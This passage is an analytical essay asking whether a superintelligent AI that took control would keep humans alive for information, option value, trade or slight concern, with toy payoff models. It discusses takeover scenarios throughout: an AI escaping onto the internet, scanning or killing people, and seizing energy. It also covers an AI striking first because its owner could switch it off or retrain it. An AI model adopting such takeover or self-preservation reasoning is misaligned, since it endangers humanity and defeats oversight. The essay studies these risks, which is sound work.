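People would lose most of the bargaining power that strikes give them. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in his AGI economy "we would not be missed". In the earlier example with 10,000 units of computing, a strike by half the workforce would reduce output by only a quarter of one percent. People could still refuse to buy things, but a boycott puts little pressure on a company that sells mainly to other companies or to the state.

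People who aren't needed for work aren't always neglected, however. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy with generous public services. Many governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. Pensioners can vote, and younger people support the spending partly because they care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves. The wage models don't imply that people would stop caring about one another once machines did the work.

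Both examples depend on institutions that formed while those in power still needed other people. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and pensioners live among workers who can strike and soldiers who can refuse an order. If machines replaced the workers and soldiers, votes and property rights would depend more on whether those in control chose to respect them. Barnett, who is broadly optimistic about living standards, acknowledges that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and by then their wages might be too low to live on. People would therefore have the most leverage to secure ownership and legal protection while employers and governments still needed their work.

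## Would a powerful AI have reasons of its own to keep people?

People who controlled the machines might still care about other people, but a superintelligence that had taken control for itself might value human lives only as a means to its own goal, such as making paperclips. Several writers argue that it would keep people even then, mostly because it could learn from them.

### What people could still teach it

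The essay *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* treats learning as a form of compression. A system that finds a pattern in its observations can store the pattern instead of every detail, and better patterns help it achieve almost any goal. To find new patterns, it needs complicated things to observe. The essay argues that simulations can't supply them, because a system that can run a simulation already has the rules behind it, and that rocks and gas planets are too simple. Human civilisation and the rest of life on Earth are the richest source of complexity anyone has found, so an AI that destroyed them would destroy its own training data.

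Even a paperclip-making AI could have a use for such data, because it might one day meet a rival superintelligence that wants to fill the universe with screwdrivers, and any pattern it had learned might help it win. It would also want to leave people alone, since interfering with them would contaminate the data. The essay therefore describes a scenario in which an AI escapes onto the internet, quietly leaves Earth and expands elsewhere, while still observing people, who may never find out that it exists.

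*AI Needs Us?* explains why a model of people might not be a good enough substitute for the real ones. For some processes, the only way to find out what will happen is to let them run. In billiards, tiny errors grow with every collision, and a forecast of the ninth has to include the gravity of a person standing beside the table. If human society is similar, a rough model might predict the economy in ordinary years but miss a small invention or cultural shift that went on to have large effects.

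People are also evidence about intelligent life elsewhere. In *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter addressed to machines, Turchin (2021) points out that an AI may want to know how often intelligent life arises and what kinds of AI it builds, because alien AIs could be dangerous. Simulating human history would help the AI estimate both, and would be harder if it had killed everyone early on.

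These arguments are right that a model of people leaves things out. But a system can learn a great deal from a simulation even if it already has the rules. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go from the start and still needed to play millions of games to discover what followed from them. Unpredictable things are also not always worth knowing. A billiard ball's position after nine collisions is very hard to forecast, but observing it teaches almost nothing about billiards.

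*AI Needs Us?* assumes that an AI would want knowledge for its own sake. One commenter objects that an AI can find more digits of pi only by computing them, so by the same reasoning it would take people apart to build bigger computers. The author replies that an AI would rather study complex things than simple ones. That may be true of an AI that wants knowledge for its own sake, but an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would want only the knowledge that helped it make them.

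The argument about aliens is better in this respect, because it involves a decision that the knowledge could improve. But after a million more years of observing people, the AI would still have learned about only one species. The part of human history most relevant to alien AIs is probably when people built an AI, which would already be on record by then.

### Would a curious AI find people interesting?

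Elon Musk avoids some of these problems by making knowledge the AI's main goal. In July 2023 he presented his new company xAI's plan to build a "maximally curious" system. He argued that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than people. Musk also thought this would be safer than programming morality into an AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

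Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity "rarely ends well for the fruit flies" they study. He wrote that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or might find people more interesting in tanks. It might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then study simulations, which could be as crude as the citizens in a city-building game if it needed nothing more detailed.

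The AI could also lose interest in people. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, found out what happened, and went back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown. People might stay interesting for longer than rats, because they keep inventing things. But another commenter on *AI Needs Us?* argues that people were never designed to be interesting, so a superintelligence could presumably design something that interested it more.

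Musk's plan also requires developers to give an AI the right kind of curiosity, but they can reward only behaviour that looks curious. Alexander imagines an AI that explores Mayan ruins and sends probes to Neptune's moons during its training. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might reach that goal most easily by emptying the solar system, leaving nothing to know. Or its curiosity might follow a formal measure of complexity on which random noise scores higher than people.

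Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, see early signs of this problem in xAI's chatbot, Grok. On the book's website, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* describes how xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows that a developer can ask for truth-seeking and get something very different, though it is little evidence of what a superintelligence would want.

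### Keeping people in case they turn out to be useful

Even an AI that saw no use for people might hesitate to destroy them, because it could find a use later. If it spares them now, it can still kill them next year, but it can't easily reverse their extinction. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023), another letter to a future AI, makes this argument, as does Turchin's letter. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the general principle in 1974, for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. They used the term *quasi-option value* for the additional value of waiting when a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive later.

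Suppose that keeping people permanently would cost an AI 10 units of resources, and that there is a 1% chance they would turn out to be worth 500. If the AI had to decide once and for all, keeping them would be worth

$$0.01\times500 - 10 = -5 ,$$

so it would kill them. But suppose it can find out whether they are useful by keeping them a little longer, which uses up 1 of the 10 units. It then has to spend the other 9 only if they are useful, so waiting is worth

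$$-1 + 0.01\times(500-9) = 3.91 .$$

The AI might not need living people to keep this option open, however. If it could scan everyone for 0.1 units and rebuild them for 20, killing them now and rebuilding them only if they proved useful would be worth

$$-0.1 + 0.01\times(500-20-9) = 4.61 .$$

With these numbers, sparing people would be better only if rebuilding them took more than 90 units. Both letters allow for this possibility. Turchin asks the AI, if it has to kill people, to do it reversibly, by freezing or scanning their brains. Miller and colleagues suggest that resurrection might take more resources than preservation, but they also ask the AI to at least make sure it can bring people back.

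The option also loses its value once the AI knows whether people are useful. In the example, there is a 99% chance that it will find them useless and get rid of them after the delay. A commenter who answered *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* in the role of an indifferent AI agreed to keep people in some form for the time being, but added, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long." The AI's uncertainty would protect people only while it lasted, as with a machine that defers to people only until it has learned what they want. The AI could also lose much more than the upkeep by waiting if people used the time to build a rival superintelligence.

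Turchin suggests some more practical uses for people. An AI could employ them in factories, use their brains as computers, have them sort rubbish, or sell information about them to aliens. He concedes that nanotechnology would sort the rubbish more cheaply. Factory work is more plausible, at least for an AI that can't yet run its own power stations and chip plants.

People could also fight back against a new AI. Turchin argues that an attempt at mass killing would increase resistance and make it more likely that someone would switch the AI off, so the AI would do better to cooperate and sell people medical treatments until no human weapon could harm it. This is a good reason for a weak AI to avoid a war, but it would no longer apply once the AI was invulnerable. By then, the AI would probably not need people's factories either.

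Both letters also warn the AI that it might be in a simulation that tests how it treats people, or that it might later meet aliens who judge it by its record. Turchin thinks it would be reasonable for an AI to use a very small share of its resources to insure against these possibilities. But the AI would have to guess what those judging it wanted. The owners of a simulation could be testing how efficiently it makes paperclips, in which case its kindness would count against it. Turchin answers that the AI could make the risks of sparing people as small as it liked, so the benefits would still be larger. His answer depends on a test of kindness being more likely than a test of efficiency, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that.

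### Are free people the best use of the resources?

An AI could learn something from people and still have better uses for the land and energy they need. Suppose that keeping everyone living as they do now would give it 100 units of information and use 50 units of resources. Keeping records of everyone, together with a small sample of living people, would give it 90 units of information and use 1 unit of resources. If a unit of information is worth a unit of resources to the AI, the first option has a net value of 50 and the second has a net value of 89. Keeping everyone would add only 10 units of information and take 49 more units of resources, or 4.9 for each added unit of information.

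Keeping everyone would be better if a unit of information were worth more than 4.9 units of resources and the AI couldn't get equally useful information elsewhere using fewer resources. If telescopes could supply it using 3 units of resources per unit of information, the AI should build telescopes instead. With a unit of information worth one unit of resources, keeping everyone would also be better if it took less than 11 units of resources, or if the records and the sample yielded less than 51 units of information.

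The sample could well yield less than that, because a few thousand people in a habitat would not have stock markets or world religions, and they might never produce the rare inventions and cultural shifts that *AI Needs Us?* emphasises. If the AI needed to study those, it would have to keep something like a whole civilisation. This would give it a reason to keep people only if what it learned helped with its goal and it could not learn the same things from simulations or from the history it already had.

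The cost of keeping people might also be very low. Turchin estimates that a space habitat would need about 10 tons of material per person, and compares the alternatives roughly as follows:

| What the AI keeps | Material required |
|---|---|
| The Earth as it is | 6 × 10²¹ tons |
| Everyone, in space habitats | about 10¹¹ tons |
| A small group of people | a few thousand tons |
| Information about people | a few milligrams |

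Habitats for everyone would take less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter that is easy to reach in the solar system. Even a tiny benefit could justify using so little, which makes this the most persuasive of the practical arguments. But a small group of people or a set of records would take less matter by an even larger factor, and an AI that wanted only information would keep one of those instead, unless the rest of humanity could teach it enough to justify the extra matter. Most people would prefer to stay on Earth, but that option would use by far the most, because the planet contains about half of the easily reached matter. The second letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, drew a reply with the same title that gives reasons not to preserve humanity. The reply accepts that some of the arguments justify keeping some people, but nowhere near as many as are alive now.

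Yudkowsky and Soares think the same problem arises for almost any goal. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that values symmetry. It could satisfy that goal better by rearranging people's atoms into far more symmetrical objects than by keeping people, even though people are fairly symmetrical and manufacture a lot of wheels. Even if it had an odd notion of symmetry that only human bodies satisfied, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

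They compare this with egg farming. People have no cheaper way to make eggs than to keep hens, yet this has not given hens good lives. Farmers bred hens that lay faster and kept them in whatever conditions produced the most eggs for the money. So an AI could need people and still treat them terribly. For free and happy people to survive on usefulness alone, they would have to be more useful than captive people, redesigned people and every machine that could do the same job.

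This argument is weaker for an AI that doesn't pursue its goal to the limit. An AI with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips might make them and leave the rest of the world alone. People would then survive because the AI had no further use for their resources, not because they were useful to it. But it might instead use the rest of the planet to guard its paperclips.

### Surviving as a specimen

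Being kept for study could be worse than extinction. Shin compares Musk's idea with a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer destroys humanity but keeps five survivors to torture. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* worries that such arguments replace a risk of extinction with a risk of vast suffering, because none gives an AI a reason to make people's lives worth living.

The complexity essay answers that an AI would learn more from people it had not disturbed. That is true for some questions. An ecologist who wants to know how wolves normally behave will keep her distance. But scientists also interfere with what they study, because it is often the only way to tell causes from effects. If an AI wanted to know how people react to famine, it could cause several famines instead of waiting, possibly for decades, for a suitable one. Simulating human history would be no less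 harmful if the simulated people could suffer, because an accurate simulation would include the wars and plagues.

An AI might also preserve people without keeping them alive in any ordinary sense. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could store their brains, or a file that records how their atoms were arranged. In the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on, though they don't consider it a happy ending, the AI later sells a copy of the file to aliens, who run the digital people in a kind of zoo.

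### Could people trade with it?

People would have more say over their treatment if the AI traded with them, because a trading partner can refuse an offer. A common objection is that a superintelligence would be so much more powerful than people that it would have as little reason to trade with them as people have to trade with ants.

Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that this is wrong about ants, which could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks inside walls and chase other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. She guesses that a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day, which is less than a human cleaner would cost. People can't force ants to do this work, and they can't buy it either, because they have no way to tell ants what they want or what they would pay.

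An AI wouldn't face that obstacle, because it could talk to people. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which might save the AI the trouble of removing her. But Grace acknowledges that ants can do many things that people can't, whereas an advanced AI might eventually do everything that people can. At that point people would be less useful to the AI than ants could be to us. The AI might also find some people unreliable partners, since an agreement with most of humanity wouldn't bind those who wanted to sabotage it.

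Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to encourage trade by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights. Under current law, the owner of an AI system can switch it off or retrain it if its goals differ from the owner's, which gives the system a reason to strike first. They represent the conflict with these payoffs:

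| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People hold back | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

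But courts could enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computer time. In the model, each exchange gives each side 3 units, and they can repeat it for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001 units, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. A patient AI and patient people would therefore both prefer to keep trading.

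The result depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only

$$\frac{3}{0.01} = 300 ,$$

and attacking is better. For trade to win, the loss of value from one exchange to the next has to be below 0.06%. It could be that small if exchanges were frequent, since little time would pass between them.

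A more serious problem is that the winner of a war gets a fixed 5,000 and the game ends. A real AI that had seized the world's land and computers could go on using them. If those resources earned it 4 units per period and trade with people would have earned it 3, trade would be the worse choice however patient the AI was. The AI would also have less to lose from a war if it was almost certain to win.

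Salib and Goldstein intend their argument mainly for AI systems of roughly human ability, and accept that much stronger ones may need nothing from people. But they think comparative advantage could keep people useful for a long time, depending on what the AI is short of. Their example is an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips but has plenty of energy, it might pay people in energy to maintain its servers, so that it can use every chip to look for primes. If it is short of energy instead, people compete with it for what it needs most, and it has a reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

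The AI could end a shortage of chips by building more, but it would then need more energy to run them. People would remain useful only if the AI faced a shortage that it couldn't relieve by taking things from them.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could have replaced the other with machines that did the same work better. A closer comparison might be the small cleaner fish that feed inside the mouths of predators. The predators could easily swallow the cleaner fish, but the arrangement lasts because predators can't clean their own teeth.

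Yudkowsky and Soares's cattle example shows what could happen once the stronger party has an alternative. People keep cows because they can't yet make beef and milk as well any other way, and several companies are trying to change that. Likewise, an AI with good enough technology could take its trading partners apart and use the material to build better ones.

People could try to deter an AI from taking over. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI valued if it did. This might deter an AI that couldn't disable the system, but an error could also set it off. Miller and colleagues suggest instead that an AI would respect people's property to show other AI systems that it can be trusted. But the other systems might not distrust an AI for taking people's property, just as shopkeepers don't usually refuse to deal with a farmer because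 he takes eggs from hens.

### If the AI cared a little

People's survival would be less precarious if the AI valued them for their own sake, because it would have a reason to keep them even when something else was more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI could treat people well if it cared about their welfare. This possibility is more promising because keeping people would take few resources, so even a weak preference might be enough.

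How weak it could be depends on how the AI weighs people against its other goals. Suppose it gives people a weight of $w$ and its own project a weight of $1-w$, and each doubling of the resources for either adds the same amount of satisfaction. If it spends a share $s$ of its resources on people, it will choose the $s$ that maximises

$$w\ln s + (1-w)\ln(1-s) ,$$

which is $s = w$. With a weight of one in a million, people would get a millionth of everything the AI had. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, as Turchin points out, that would be the energy of 100,000 stars.

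An AI that valued every additional paperclip as much as the first would be less generous. The 10 tons of material in one person's share of a habitat could make about ten million one-gram paperclips, so the AI would keep that person alive only if it valued their life more than those paperclips. A slight concern for people could therefore save everyone or no one, depending on whether the AI's other wants become less urgent as it satisfies them.

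There are reasons to expect that a powerful AI would have some concern for people. Developers train language models on human writing, much of which treats people's lives as important, and then train them further to be helpful. This would probably have some effect on what a later system wanted. Salib and Goldstein raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that AI systems trained on human text might come to prefer that people do certain tasks. Human societies also protect some groups that have little to offer them economically. The complexity essay cites the protection of Nicobar islanders from outside contact as evidence that powerful beings value complexity, but concern for the islanders themselves seems a more likely explanation.

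Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such concern would survive as a system became more capable. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they point out that our ancestors' tastes led them to eat reasonably healthy food on the savannah, while the same tastes lead people with modern technology to eat Oreos. Training might similarly produce an AI that treats people well in familiar situations because it wants something that usually goes with treating them well. Once it had more options, it might get what it wants without people. For example, an AI that wanted to receive grateful messages could build machines to send them.

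To protect people, an AI that cared about them would also have to care about the right things. An AI that valued human happiness in general might replace the people alive today with others who were easier to please. One that valued people's survival but not their freedom might keep them safe in conditions they hated. A weak concern can also lose to a stronger want, as people's concern for hens often has. Many people dislike how farms treat the birds, and their objections have put some pressure on farmers, but most people also want cheap eggs.

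Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a powerful AI is to care enough about people to spare them. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers put the chance that people lose control of advanced AI, with extinction or a similarly bad outcome, at about 19%. James Miller, in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, puts humanity's chance of survival at 10% to 40%, and thinks the best hope is that even an AI with other goals would see some practical benefit in keeping people. Neither figure separates AI systems that would spare people for their usefulness from those that would spare them out of concern. The difference would matter a great deal to the survivors, who would have to stay useful to the first kind of AI but might be free to live as they liked under the second.
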